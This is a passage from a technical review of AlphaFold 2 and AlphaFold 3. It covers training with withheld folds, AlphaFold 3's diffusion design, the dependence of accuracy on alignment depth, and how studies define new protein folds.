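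Small differences in the table may be noise. Three runs with 10,000 random chains converged at noticeably different speeds, and some runs with the original training recipe stalled at an lDDT of 0.30 to 0.35 for thousands of steps before suddenly improving. Ahdritz and colleagues later got all 15 new runs to converge quickly by lifting the 10 Å limit on the backbone loss for about 10% of the proteins in each batch, instead of for every protein in 10% of the batches. The experiments with withheld folds came before this change.

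The most drastic experiment withheld nearly all the helices or nearly all the strands from training. One network was trained only on CATH's mainly helical class, with 15,400 chains, and another only on the mainly strand class, with 21,100. Both had an lDDT above 0.7 on domains outside these two classes, most of which contain both helices and strands. On the CAMEO proteins, the helix-trained network scored 0.689 and the strand-trained network 0.713, well below the 0.81 of a network trained on 10,000 random chains.

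The helix-trained network still identified 74% of the strand residues in the CAMEO proteins, and the strand-trained network identified 84% of the helix residues. But the helix-trained network predicted too many helices. Its published scores imply that about 72% of the residues it placed in helices were actually in helices, compared with about 81% for the strand-trained network.

Two examples show the errors each network made on an unfamiliar protein, though neither failed completely. Lsi1, a channel that carries silicon into rice roots, consists almost entirely of helices, and the human protein TMED1 consists mostly of sheets. The helix-trained network predicted Lsi1 accurately, but in TMED1 it failed to form proper sheets and added a small helix that does not exist. The strand-trained network predicted TMED1 reasonably well, but in Lsi1 it misaligned the helices and added a false sheet.

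Proteins in the mainly helical class contain a few strands, and vice versa, so these networks were still trained on some examples of the missing element. The experiment therefore shows that the network can learn about strands from few examples, but not that it can predict them without having been trained on any.

### The order in which structure is learned

Ahdritz and colleagues also found that the network learned to predict short fragments before whole proteins. After 1,000 steps, the average GDT-TS was above 50 for ten-residue fragments but below 10 for whole proteins. By step 3,000 the scores were about 90 and 70, and by the end of training the gap was about ten points.

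Early in training, the overall predicted shape was roughly a line along the protein's longest axis. It then spread out into something closer to a flat sheet, and only later filled three dimensions.

During training, helices appeared in the predictions before sheets, and rarer elements such as unusual turns appeared last. Most helices went from missing to complete almost immediately instead of growing piece by piece. Early predictions were better for short helices and narrow sheets than for long or wide ones, but by the end of training size made almost no difference.

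The network placed the chain roughly correctly before it formed proper helices and sheets, which seems to conflict with its learning local structure first. The measurements probably explain this. A ten-residue fragment can have a good GDT-TS even when its atoms are an ångström or two out of place. DSSP identifies helices and sheets from hydrogen bonds, which require more precise positions. A stretch of chain can therefore have nearly the right shape before DSSP labels it a strand.

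### What the withheld folds shared with the rest

Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns that connect short stretches of sequence and alignment to structure, and much less from whole folds. A withheld topology still consists of helices, strands and turns that occur in thousands of training proteins. Many withheld topologies also share larger pieces with known folds, such as a helix packed across two neighbouring strands. Lu and colleagues' later editing experiments fit this account, because small changes to the network's features for charge turned two neighbouring helices into a hairpin.

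The boundaries between CATH categories may also have made the test easier. Ahdritz and colleagues counted a fold as withheld if its CATH category was missing from the training set, but they did not set a maximum TM-score between training and test structures. Some regions of fold space are nearly continuous, so a withheld domain could closely resemble a training domain with a different label. Withholding an entire architecture reduces this overlap but doesn't remove local structures that different architectures share.

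The lDDT ignores distances beyond 15 Å, so a model with good local structure can score fairly well even if distant parts are in the wrong places. Ahdritz and colleagues compared fragments with whole proteins and found that training on fewer folds reduced the accuracy of global structure more than that of local structure. An lDDT of 0.6 on a withheld fold is far above the median of 0.20 for deliberately wrong folds, but it does not show that the network predicted the new fold correctly.

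The test proteins also kept their alignments, which is the most important limit on the experiment. With a deep alignment, a network can assemble an unfamiliar fold from rules that hold for every fold. Alignment columns that vary together usually indicate residues in contact, the distances between residues must be consistent, and a helix always has about the same shape. Methods older than AlphaFold could find contacts from coevolution without training on any solved structures. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2 learns to relate structure to alignments rather than to single sequences, and that it had not been shown to be useful without a coevolution signal.

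The results therefore apply mainly to proteins with a new fold and many sequenced relatives. Testing proteins with a new fold and few relatives would require withholding the fold from training and removing the alignment in the same experiment.

Results from the short training runs may also understate what the fully trained network can do. Ahdritz and colleagues found that the network's ability to tell good models of a protein from bad ones develops slowly, long after the rapid early gains in accuracy. If this ability helps with unfamiliar folds, a run that stops after 7,000 steps would miss most of the benefit.

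Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé got a less favourable result when they retrained a version of AlphaFold 2, called CFold, with alternative conformations of the same proteins withheld. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that CFold predicted 57% of the withheld conformations correctly but consistently did poorly on large changes of shape.

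## What AlphaFold 3 changed

In May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, introduced AlphaFold 3, which replaced much of AlphaFold 2's design. It is a single network that predicts the structures of proteins in complexes with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) attributes most of the changes to the need to handle all these molecules without special rules for each. The redesign did not target unfamiliar proteins, but it matters for them because AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment much less and makes a new kind of mistake.

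### Tokens for any molecule

AlphaFold 2 builds a protein from residue frames and side-chain angles, which don't suit an arbitrary drug molecule. AlphaFold 3 instead uses one token for each standard amino acid, one for each nucleotide (a unit of DNA or RNA), and one for each remaining atom.

AlphaFold 3 represents myoglobin with 196 tokens, one for each of its 153 residues and one for each of the 43 non-hydrogen atoms in the haem group that holds its iron. The pair representation has 128 features for each pair of tokens, or about 4.9 million entries. If the protein also had one token per non-hydrogen atom, there would be about 1,240 tokens, and the triangle operations would need roughly 250 times as much computation.

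According to *The Illustrated AlphaFold*, a detailed walkthrough of the network, AlphaFold 3 starts with features for each atom, such as its element, its charge and its position in a standard shape of its residue or molecule. Nearby atoms exchange information through attention, and the network then averages the atom features within each token. The starting features for each pair of tokens are a sum of terms for the two tokens and their relative position, much as in AlphaFold 2, plus a term for any chemical bonds that the user specifies.

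### Four blocks for the alignment

AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment in a separate MSA module with only four blocks, instead of in all 48 blocks of the Evoformer. Each of the four still has an outer product mean, but the update along each row is simpler:

$$m_{si} \leftarrow m_{si} + \text{Linear}\Big(g_{si}\odot\sum_j \operatorname{softmax}_j(b_{ij})\,v_{sj}\Big)$$

AlphaFold 3 removes the queries and keys from row attention, so the weights come only from the pair representation and are the same for every sequence. For myoglobin, which has 153 residues, AlphaFold 2 computes about 12 million attention scores per head in this step when the alignment has 512 rows, while AlphaFold 3 computes 153 × 153 = 23,409. AlphaFold 3 also has no column attention, so different sequences exchange information only in the outer product mean.

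After the fourth block, the network drops the alignment, so any coevolution signal that later steps use must already be in the pair representation. The single representation receives the amino-acid frequencies in each column at the start, but these contain no coevolution signal.

The Pairformer then runs for 48 blocks. It applies the same triangle operations as the Evoformer and updates the single representation by attention, biased by the pair features. The single representation doesn't update the pair representation in turn, so the Evoformer's two-way exchange is gone. This fits Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' finding that Boltz-1, which copies this design, can work without the single updates.

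AlphaFold 3 processes the alignment much less than AlphaFold 2 does, but it is no less dependent on homologs. Abramson and colleagues compared it with AlphaFold-Multimer v2.3, a version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had retrained on protein complexes. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on single chains, but its accuracy fell in a very similar way as the alignment became shallower.

Four outer products apparently extract most of what AlphaFold 2 got from the alignment with 48, so AlphaFold 3's dependence on the alignment seems to come from the information in it, not the amount of processing. Nothing replaces that information when the search finds no homologs. AlphaFold 3 also omits AlphaFold 2's training task of restoring hidden residues, which had mainly helped with shallow alignments.

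AlphaFold 3 is much better than its predecessor at predicting how an antibody binds its target, although antibody and target have no shared evolutionary history and so no coevolution for the network to use. Abramson and colleagues take this as a sign that the network can model the chemistry and physics of some interactions without an alignment. But each partner can still have its own alignment, from which the network can work out that partner's shape. The result is about fitting two proteins together, which is a different problem from folding one chain from a single sequence.

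### Denoising the atoms

A diffusion module replaces AlphaFold 2's structure module. During training, the developers add random noise of size σ to the true atom positions $x^*$, and the module learns to recover them:

$$x = x^{*} + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad D(x,\sigma) \approx x^{*}$$

Here ε is standard random noise and $D$ is the module's estimate, which also depends on the single and pair representations. When the noise is large, the module can only learn the overall arrangement. When the noise is small, the arrangement is already visible, and the module learns bond lengths and other local chemistry. AlphaFold 3 therefore does not use AlphaFold 2's frames, side-chain angles or penalties for incorrect bond geometry.

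To make a prediction, the module starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. In its simplest form, each step is

$$x \leftarrow D + \frac{\sigma_{\text{next}}}{\sigma}\,(x - D)$$

If the noise level falls from 50 Å to 40 Å, each atom moves 20% of the way toward its currently estimated position. AlphaFold 3 also adds a little fresh noise at each step.

A toy case shows how this differs from predicting one answer. Suppose an atom sits at either −5 Å or +5 Å on a line, with equal probability. A network that has to give one position with the smallest squared error would choose 0, where the atom never is. For a diffusion model, the best estimate given a noisy position $x$ and noise level $\sigma$ is $5\tanh(5x/\sigma^2)$. If $x$ is 3 Å and $\sigma$ is 50 Å, the estimate is 0.03 Å, almost midway between the two positions. Once $\sigma$ has fallen to 2 Å, the same $x$ gives 4.99 Å. Each run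 therefore ends close to one of the two real positions, and different runs can end at different ones.

The diffusion module has no built-in rotation symmetry. The developers rotate and shift the structures at random during training, so the module learns to treat every orientation as equally valid. This adds little computation because the module needs much less of it than the rest of the network, so each training structure goes through the module as 48 copies at once, each with different noise. The result agrees with the earlier finding that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy without invariant point attention.

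The new module sometimes gets handedness wrong. On PoseBusters, a test set of 428 proteins with bound small molecules, 4.4% of predictions contained a mirror-image error, even though the input shapes had the correct handedness and the ranking penalized such errors. Whole chains also occasionally overlap, mostly in very large complexes of protein and DNA or RNA.

AlphaFold 3 learned local structure first, as OpenFold had. Its scores within single chains reached 97% of their maximum in the first 20,000 training steps, while its scores for contacts between proteins needed 60,000 steps to reach that level. Some abilities peaked early and then declined, which Abramson and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the few training examples for those abilities. They adjusted how often the network trained on each kind of data and stopped training early. If AlphaFold 3 can overfit to rare kinds of complex,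 it could also overfit to rare folds, but they did not report results by fold.

### Twenty-five samples per prediction

AlphaFold 3 can predict several structures for one protein because each run starts from random noise. By default, Abramson and colleagues ran the whole network with five random seeds, drew five diffusion samples from each, and kept the sample with the network's highest confidence score.

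The top-ranked predictions of antibody complexes kept improving as the number of seeds rose to 1,000, but the developers saw no comparable gain for other kinds of molecule. Drawing one diffusion sample per seed instead of five made little difference, so the useful variety in predictions comes from rerunning the earlier parts of the network.

One source of that variety is the alignment, since each run uses a random selection of its rows. If the alignment contains only the query, every selection is the same. EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* still suggests generating many predictions and ranking them carefully for proteins without close homologs, though its example is antibodies.

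The samples also don't represent the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution. Cereblon, a human protein that marks others for destruction, is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form both with and without a drug, and ten samples without one were all closed.

Abramson and colleagues' main tests of AlphaFold 3 provide little evidence about how it handles new folds. They trained it on structures released by 30 September 2021 and tested it on 8,856 complexes from May 2022 to January 2023. For the harder comparisons, they removed chains with more than 40% sequence identity to a training chain, but the remaining chains could still have known folds. They showed one success on a complex with a fold they call novel, the bacterial enzyme AziU3/U2, where the predicted position of the bound molecule was 1.92 Å from its true position.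 They chose this example, so it doesn't indicate how often the network succeeds.

### Invented structure

Many proteins have disordered regions, stretches of chain with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually shows these as long, loose ribbons, which are easy to recognize. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, which produces sharp local detail even where it has little basis for placing the atoms. Early versions often filled disordered regions with compact, plausible structure that does not exist.

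The developers mainly used cross-distillation, which means training one network on another's predictions, to stop AlphaFold 3 from inventing structure in disordered regions. They added structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to draw these regions as loose ribbons, as AlphaFold-Multimer does. This greatly reduced the invented structure on a standard test of disorder prediction. They also changed the ranking to favour predictions with more surface exposed to water, since invented structure tends to be compact.

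AlphaFold 3 can still predict spurious helices in disordered regions. EMBL-EBI describes such cases as quite rare and notes that their pLDDT is usually well below 50. Ribbons had been a useful warning for unfamiliar proteins, so users now have to rely more on the confidence score. If AlphaFold-Multimer produced ribbons for a protein because it had too few homologs to fold it, AlphaFold 3 may have learned through cross-distillation to do the same for similar proteins.

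A later test found a much higher error rate, but it measured something different. In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins from DisProt, a database of experimentally confirmed disorder, and classed 22% of the residues as hallucinations. They counted a residue as predicted to be ordered if its pLDDT was above 70, without examining the predicted shape. A residue that was actually ordered but had a pLDDT of 65 therefore counted as a hallucination, while a helix wrongly predicted in a disordered region with the same score did not. The 22% is the share of residues where pLDDT and DisProt disagree, in either direction.

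Gopalan and Narayanan also found that the scores hardly changed between three seeds, so agreement among runs is weak evidence that a region is really ordered. A further 10% of residues had confident predictions where DisProt records disorder that can turn into order, for example when the protein binds a partner. When the researchers modelled 17 of these proteins again with a partner included, 89% of residues kept the same label. AlphaFold 3 may often predict the bound form whether or not the partner is present, as it did with cereblon. That would make sense for a network trained on the PDB, where such proteins appear mainly in their ordered state.

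### The same plan in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind lets academics run AlphaFold 3 but has not released its training code, as Drug Discovery Online (2025) noted. The OpenFold Consortium, a nonprofit group of universities and companies, released a preview of an open reproduction called OpenFold3 in October 2025. In March 2026 it released an improved version, the training data and the full training code. The consortium reports accuracy competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule but says antibody complexes are still a weak point. As of April 2026, it still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as a goal.

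The training code may be more useful than the scores for studying how these networks handle unfamiliar proteins. Researchers can use it to train a network like AlphaFold 3 without certain folds and measure the effect, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with AlphaFold 2's design.

*Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) kept the same overall plan and added a module that estimates how tightly a small molecule binds. The team trained it on PDB structures released before June 2023, simulations of moving proteins, and predictions from AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1. On complexes from 2024 and 2025 that differed significantly from the training data of every model tested, Boltz-2 performed slightly worse than AlphaFold 3. It improved on Boltz-1 most for RNA and for complexes of DNA and protein, where the team had added the most predicted structures. This suggests that training on predictions can partly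 compensate for scarce experimental data. An optional version also applies simple physical forces during denoising, which reduces overlaps between atoms but is not meant to correct a wrong fold.

Isomorphic Labs announced the largest reported advance, its Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), on 10 February 2026. The company tested it on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that sorts complexes of proteins and small molecules by their similarity to the training data. In the least similar group, IsoDDE succeeded in 50% of cases and AlphaFold 3 in 23.3%, according to Clinical Laboratory International.

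This is strong evidence that IsoDDE generalizes better to new binding sites and new molecules, but it is not evidence about new folds. If a chemist made an unusual molecule that fitted into a new cavity in myoglobin, the complex would be new to the network, but the fold would be familiar because the PDB contains many globins. The antibody results, where IsoDDE made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3, also concern how molecules fit together.

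Outside researchers can't tell where the gain comes from, because Isomorphic has not disclosed the method. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi, whose lab helps develop OpenFold3, calls Isomorphic's model a major advance and thinks its results on dissimilar molecules suggest something novel. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda points out that Isomorphic had sought access to companies' private structures, so extra data may have helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his team is finding large gains with public data.

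### The end of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. According to 凤凰网's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, DeepMind had moved most of the original paper's authors to other teams over the previous year. Some went to projects based on Gemini, Google's large language model, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel were leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company.

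Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, said the company had changed its strategy. For nine years it organized research around single scientific problems with clear goals. It now concentrates on Gemini-based systems that assist scientists and may eventually automate parts of their work.

Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, found that outside scientists were not alarmed. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised by the breakup, because DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and had passed it. He had said in 2020 that AlphaFold had largely solved structure prediction, but he told Randolph that related problems remain open, including how proteins change shape and how molecules bind to them. DeepMind has kept the AlphaFold database and prediction server running, and outside groups had reproduced and extended much of the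 work before the team broke up.

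## Proteins with few known relatives

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both lose accuracy when the search finds few homologs. In the extreme case, the alignment contains only the query, and AlphaFold 2's equations show what the network loses.

### An alignment with one row

Only two of the Evoformer's nine operations combine information from different sequences. One is column attention, in which each sequence gathers features from all the sequences at the same position. With one sequence, the softmax runs over a single score, and $e^x/e^x = 1$ whatever the score is. The update reduces to

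$$m_{1i} \leftarrow m_{1i} + \text{Linear}\left(g_{1i}\odot v_{1i}\right)$$

Each residue receives a transformed copy of its own features, so the operation adds nothing from outside the query.

The other operation is the outer product mean, which normally writes coevolution into the pair representation. Hayduk explains that a consistent pattern between two columns survives the averaging over sequences, while unrelated variation washes out. The surviving pattern is the difference between the average table and the table that the two columns would give if they varied independently:

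$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} u_{si}\otimes w_{sj} \;-\; \bar u_i\otimes\bar w_j$$

The bars mark averages over the $S$ rows. In the toy alignment of arginines and glutamates, every entry of $C_{ij}$ is +¼ or −¼. If an alignment has only one row, each average equals the vector itself, so $C_{ij}$ is zero for every pair of residues.

The network still receives the single product $u_{1i}\otimes w_{1j}$, but this product can be misleading. Suppose that only the first row of the toy alignment remains, with R in one column and E in the other. The linear layer described earlier, which adds the opposite-charge cells and subtracts the like-charge ones, outputs 1, just as it did for four coupled sequences. But it now outputs 1 for every pair of oppositely charged residues. Human myoglobin has 22 positively charged residues (lysines and arginines) and 22 negatively charged ones, which makes 484 such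 pairs, most of them far apart in the folded protein.

When a protein has few known relatives, the operations that don't depend on comparing sequences still work. Row attention lets each residue collect features from the rest of the query sequence, so the outer product for a pair of residues can reflect more than those two amino acids. For example, water-avoiding residues at every third or fourth position suggest a helix with one side buried, and at every second position they suggest a strand. The network learned these patterns from its training proteins, and they are probably much better at indicating where the helices are than which helices pack together.

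Wang (2022) compared AlphaFold 2 with RoseTTAFold and trRosettaX, two other networks that use alignments. With a single sequence as input, all three were about equally accurate, as expected if AlphaFold 2 gets most of its advantage from the alignment. All three did poorly on orphan proteins, which are natural proteins with no detectable homologs. Networks built for single sequences have since done better on some orphans.

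### The threshold near 30 sequences

Jumper and colleagues measured the effect of alignment depth on PDB chains released after the training cut-off. AlphaFold 2 is also weak on chains held in shape by other proteins, which its input does not include, so they left out chains that make more than a quarter of their long-range contacts with different proteins. For the remaining chains, accuracy fell substantially when the median Neff was below about 30, and increasing it beyond about 100 brought only slight gains. They smoothed the curves over a window of 0.2 in log₁₀(Neff), a factor of about 1.6, so the threshold of 30 is approximate.

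"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" plots accuracy against alignment depth separately for two groups of chains. In 6,743 chains, solved homologs with at least 30% sequence identity covered more than 60% of the residues. In another 1,596, they covered less than 30%. Proteins with few sequenced relatives often have no solved relatives either, so a single curve could have made the effect of missing templates look like an effect of shallow alignments. The split does not control for new folds, because a chain in the poorly covered group may still have a fold that the network learned from unrelated proteins.

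A simple calculation shows why the benefit of more sequences might be concentrated in this range. Suppose that every column of myoglobin's alignment has two equally common types of residue, the sequences are independent, and a typical real contact keeps its two residues matched in 80% of sequences. Some of the protein's 11,628 pairs of positions will show a correlation at least that strong by chance:

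| Independent sequences | Expected chance correlations as strong as a real contact |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 |
| 30 | 33 |
| 100 | Far fewer than 1 |

With 10 sequences, the false signals would overwhelm the real ones. With 30, the network could reject many of the remaining false signals because they don't fit the rest of the structure, and with 100 almost none would remain. Real columns are much messier, and Neff does not count truly independent sequences, so the close match with the measured thresholds is partly luck.

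The threshold also explains why, in the earlier database test, removing BFD and MGnify hardly affected most CASP14 proteins but changed the GDT of a few by more than 20 points. Reducing a protein's effective sequences from 400 to 200 should barely affect the accuracy of its prediction, but reducing them from 40 to 10 may cause AlphaFold to get the fold wrong. Jumper and colleagues interpret the outliers in the same way.

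### Crystal structures that predictions could not solve

Crystallographers have tested predicted structures in a way that doesn't depend on similarity scores. An X-ray experiment records the intensities of the scattered beams but not their phases, and computing a structure requires both. In molecular replacement, researchers estimate the phases by placing a model of a similar structure in the crystal. If no model is close enough, they need an extra experiment, such as single-wavelength anomalous diffraction (SAD), which uses the scattering from particular atoms.

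Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, tried to solve 406 structures again from predictions alone. Other groups had solved these structures with SAD and deposited them between July 2022 and October 2023. Models from AlphaFold 2 or ColabFold, a faster version with a different sequence search, solved 356 after little or no editing. Splitting models into domains, using other networks and placing ideal helices solved another 38. None of these methods solved the remaining 12, or 3%.

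Keegan and colleagues expected these 12 to be mostly orphans or members of small families. They divided Neff by the protein's length and used a published threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to about 31 sequences for myoglobin. Four of the 12 fell below the threshold in the AlphaFold 2 runs and eight in the ColabFold runs. But with ColabFold, so did more than a third of the easily solved structures, or about 120 proteins. A shallow alignment therefore raises the risk of failure but doesn't make it likely, at least for this purpose.

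Coiled coils, in which helices wind around one another, set the failures apart more clearly. Seven of the 12 contained them, compared with 12% of the easily solved set. Some crystals also had low resolution or many copies of the protein, and in those cases even a perfect model can fail.

The 3% is not an estimate of how often AlphaFold fails on natural proteins. The set is probably harder than average, because crystallographers often turn to SAD when no model is close enough. But they also use SAD for other reasons, such as locating bound ions, and Keegan and colleagues found that structures already in the PDB would have been enough for molecular replacement in 145 of the 406 cases. They point out that the 12 failures are only about 0.1% of the structures solved by either method in that period. On the other hand, the set leaves out orphans that nobody has crystallized, and molecular replacement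 can succeed with a model that is only partly right.

Templates can make up for missing sequences, as they did for the PDB entry 7snr. ColabFold found almost no homologs and, running without templates, produced a model with an r.m.s.d. of 2.7 Å. AlphaFold 2 used the solved structures of four homologs as templates and reached 1.3 Å, which was accurate enough to solve the crystal structure.

AlphaFold 3 came out as the study was ending, and it solved one of the 12 proteins. That protein had been too large for the team to model with AlphaFold 2 on their system, so the success may not reflect a better network.

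### Searching more sequences

Researchers can also deepen a shallow alignment by searching more thoroughly for homologs. Zheng, Wuyun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2*, built a pipeline that searches 40 billion sequences, many of them from environmental samples. It runs three search strategies in parallel and moves on to larger databases only when an alignment is still too shallow. It produces up to ten alignments, makes a quick prediction from each, and keeps the alignment that gives the highest pLDDT.

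They gave these alignments to AlphaFold 2 and tested it on 132 CASP domains without clear templates. The average TM-score rose from 0.781 with the standard search to 0.821. Almost all of the gain came from 46 difficult domains, where the average rose from 0.517 to 0.626. On the other 86, which both versions predicted well, it rose only from 0.922 to 0.925.

The pipeline achieved this gain with fewer sequences on average than AlphaFold 2's standard search (2,279 against 2,724). Its sequences were more varied, so its average Neff was higher (93.7 against 84.5). When Zheng and colleagues removed their own environmental databases, the pipeline still beat the standard search, but by a smaller margin, so both the search method and the extra data helped.

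The clearest example is the CASP14 domain T1043-D1. The standard search found two homologs (Neff 0.16), and AlphaFold 2 got the fold wrong, with a TM-score of 0.20. The deeper search found 42 homologs (Neff 2.2), and the TM-score rose to 0.73. Zheng and colleagues correct Neff for protein length. If the two original homologs count as two distinct sequences, a Neff of 2.2 corresponds to about 28 distinct sequences, close to Jumper and colleagues' threshold.

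Zheng and colleagues then modeled 5,042 human proteins that had an average pLDDT below 70 in the public AlphaFold database. With the new alignments, 1,934 of them reached 70 or more. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because the pipeline picks the alignment with the highest pLDDT, the same score used to measure the improvement. Most of these proteins also have no experimental structure. The CASP results are better evidence because they compare the models with solved structures.

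### What the alignment contributes

To explain the threshold, Jumper and colleagues suggested that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right structure in its early stages, but can then refine that structure into an accurate model without relying much on the alignment.

If this is right, extra sequences should help a lot when the fold is wrong and very little when it is already right. Zheng and colleagues' results fit this well. Their deeper alignments hardly changed the models of the 86 domains that AlphaFold 2 already predicted well, while T1043-D1 went from a wrong fold to a mostly correct one. Of the 1,934 human proteins that newly reached a pLDDT of 70, 80% had a substantially different overall shape from the earlier prediction (a TM-score below 0.6 between the two models).

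A rough structure from another source should also be able to replace the alignment. The templates for 7snr seem to have done this. However, this is only one protein, and the two programs also used different searches.

The evidence that the alignment matters mainly in the early stages is less direct. AlphaFold 3 drops the alignment after four blocks and still predicts single chains more accurately than AlphaFold 2. This shows that a network can be built to use the alignment only early, but not that AlphaFold 2 works this way. ORF8 is a difficult case for the hypothesis because AlphaFold 2 kept rearranging its structure through nearly all the blocks. For proteins like this, finding the fold and refining it may not be separate stages. The earlier finding that removing both invariant point attention and recycling most harmed predictions from shallow alignments also suggests this.

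If this hypothesis holds, a prediction from too few sequences will often have the wrong fold, rather than the right fold with imprecise details, and local refinement will not correct the fold.

### Why the relatives are missing

Whether a deeper search helps depends on why the first one found so little. In some families, the databases already contain relatives, but they have changed too much for the search programs to recognize. Viral proteins are the usual example, because viruses evolve quickly. Two of the four structures that Keegan and colleagues could solve only with the language model ESMFold came from viruses. For one of them, 7qrr, Neff divided by length was only 0.01, and AlphaFold 2's model had an r.m.s.d. of 4.1 Å. Zheng and colleagues list eight domains besides T1043-D1, including ORF8 from SARS-CoV-2, where their pipeline raised the TM-score by more than 0.3.

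Other families have relatives that nobody has sequenced, or whose sequences are missing from the standard databases. *Rapidly evolving aphid gall effector proteins exhibit saposin-like folds* (2026) describes bicycle proteins, a fast-evolving family in aphids that cause galls on plants. The researchers entered two of them as targets in the 2022 CASP. Only two of 162 groups predicted the first correctly, and both used alignments of bicycle proteins from the researchers' earlier work. No group predicted the second, which had the lowest scores of any target, possibly because no public database yet contained its homologs. Neither structure matched anything in the PDB, but AlphaFold 2 can predict bicycle proteins when given a custom alignment, so the missing sequences seem to have been a bigger obstacle for this family than the unfamiliar structure.

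Parasites have many proteins of this kind. *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins* (2026) examines 8,974 groups of related proteins from eight species of *Meloidogyne*, a genus of worms that live on plant roots. These proteins have no known homologs outside the genus, so the researchers built an alignment for each group from the *Meloidogyne* sequences. If each species has one copy of a protein, the alignment has eight rows, and its Neff may be much lower because the species are closely related. This is better than a single row but still well short of 30.

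Finally, some proteins have no distant relatives. A gene can arise from DNA that did not previously code for a protein, and a gene that arose recently may exist in only one species or a few closely related ones. Sequencing more individuals of the same species adds nearly identical sequences, which hardly raise Neff. *GhostFold* (2025) notes that enlarging the databases gives diminishing returns for proteins with few or no detectable homologs, while storage and computing costs keep growing. It proposes generating artificial alignments instead.

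### More samples from AlphaFold 3

EMBL-EBI lists orphan proteins among the targets that AlphaFold 3 struggles to model, and suggests generating many predictions for them and ranking the results.

Whether this works depends on two things. Some of the samples must be right, and the confidence score must be able to pick them out. If each sample has an independent probability $p$ of being right and the ranking never makes a mistake, the chance of success with $n$ samples is

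$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sample independently has a $p$ = 1% chance of success, at least one of 25 samples succeeds 22% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always does. If $p$ = 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 samples succeeds is less than 10%.

For antibodies, $p$ may often be large enough, since the network can usually predict the shape of both partners and only has to find how they fit together. An orphan is harder because the network has to find the fold. Runs on an orphan also vary less, because there are no alignment rows to choose between.

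Abramson and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of seeds for 875 clusters of single protein chains with low similarity to the training data, and did not see the large gains they saw for antibodies. Many of these proteins had deep alignments and little left to gain, so the average could hide an improvement for the few with shallow ones. A separate plot for proteins below the depth threshold would show whether it does. Until someone makes one, a deeper search is the better-supported remedy, and heavy sampling is mainly worth trying when the search finds nothing more.

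## Natural and designed proteins with new folds

AlphaFold's accuracy is hard to measure on proteins that have many sequenced homologs but a new fold, because new folds are rare and studies define them differently.

### How a fold comes to count as new

Researchers normally compare a structure with every entry in a reference database and call its fold new if the best match scores below some limit. Whether a fold counts as new therefore depends on the limit, the database and the database's date.

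Suppose a test set has six proteins whose closest matches in the training data have TM-scores of 0.38, 0.44, 0.48, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59. A network predicts the fold correctly for all but the first two. The result then depends on the limit:

| A fold is new if its closest match scores below | New folds in the test | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

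The developers could truthfully report success on two-thirds of new folds, a third of them, or none, depending on how similar a fold can be to the training structures and still count as new. With a similarity limit of 0.6, half of the "new" folds have a match above 0.5, which usually means that the network has trained on the same fold.

The TM-score also depends on which of the two structures supplies the length $L$. For example, a 150-residue domain's closest match might have 80 residues, each 2 Å from the corresponding residue in the domain. With $L$ = 150, the TM-score is 0.45, so the fold counts as new if the limit is 0.5 but not if it is 0.4. With $L$ = 80, the score is 0.72, and the fold is not new under either limit.

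Changing the database can have a similar effect. *Protein Language Models Spawn New-to-Nature Structures*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, describes a search for artificial sequences with unfamiliar predicted structures. After similar results were grouped, 916 candidates had no match above 0.5 in CATH. Comparing them with AlphaFold's database of predicted structures, at the same limit, ruled out about one in six and left 762.

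Whether a fold counts as new in a test of AlphaFold depends on the training cut-off of the version being tested. A fold first solved in 2020 is new to AlphaFold 2 but not to AlphaFold 3. CATH's releases don't follow either cut-off, and a fold that is new to CATH may have been in the PDB for years.

New folds are a small share of new structures by any definition. For the 2024 release of the CATH database, Waman and colleagues placed 64,844 PDB domains in existing superfamilies and found 250 new folds, about one for every 260 domains.

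### AlphaFold 2 on structures newer than its training data

Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 chains that were newer than any structure in its training set. They left out chains that shared more than 40% sequence identity with a training-set template over more than 1% of the chain's length. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å over the best-fitting 95% of residues. This is larger than the 0.96 Å at CASP14, but the CASP figure is for single domains, while errors on whole chains include mistakes in how domains pack together.

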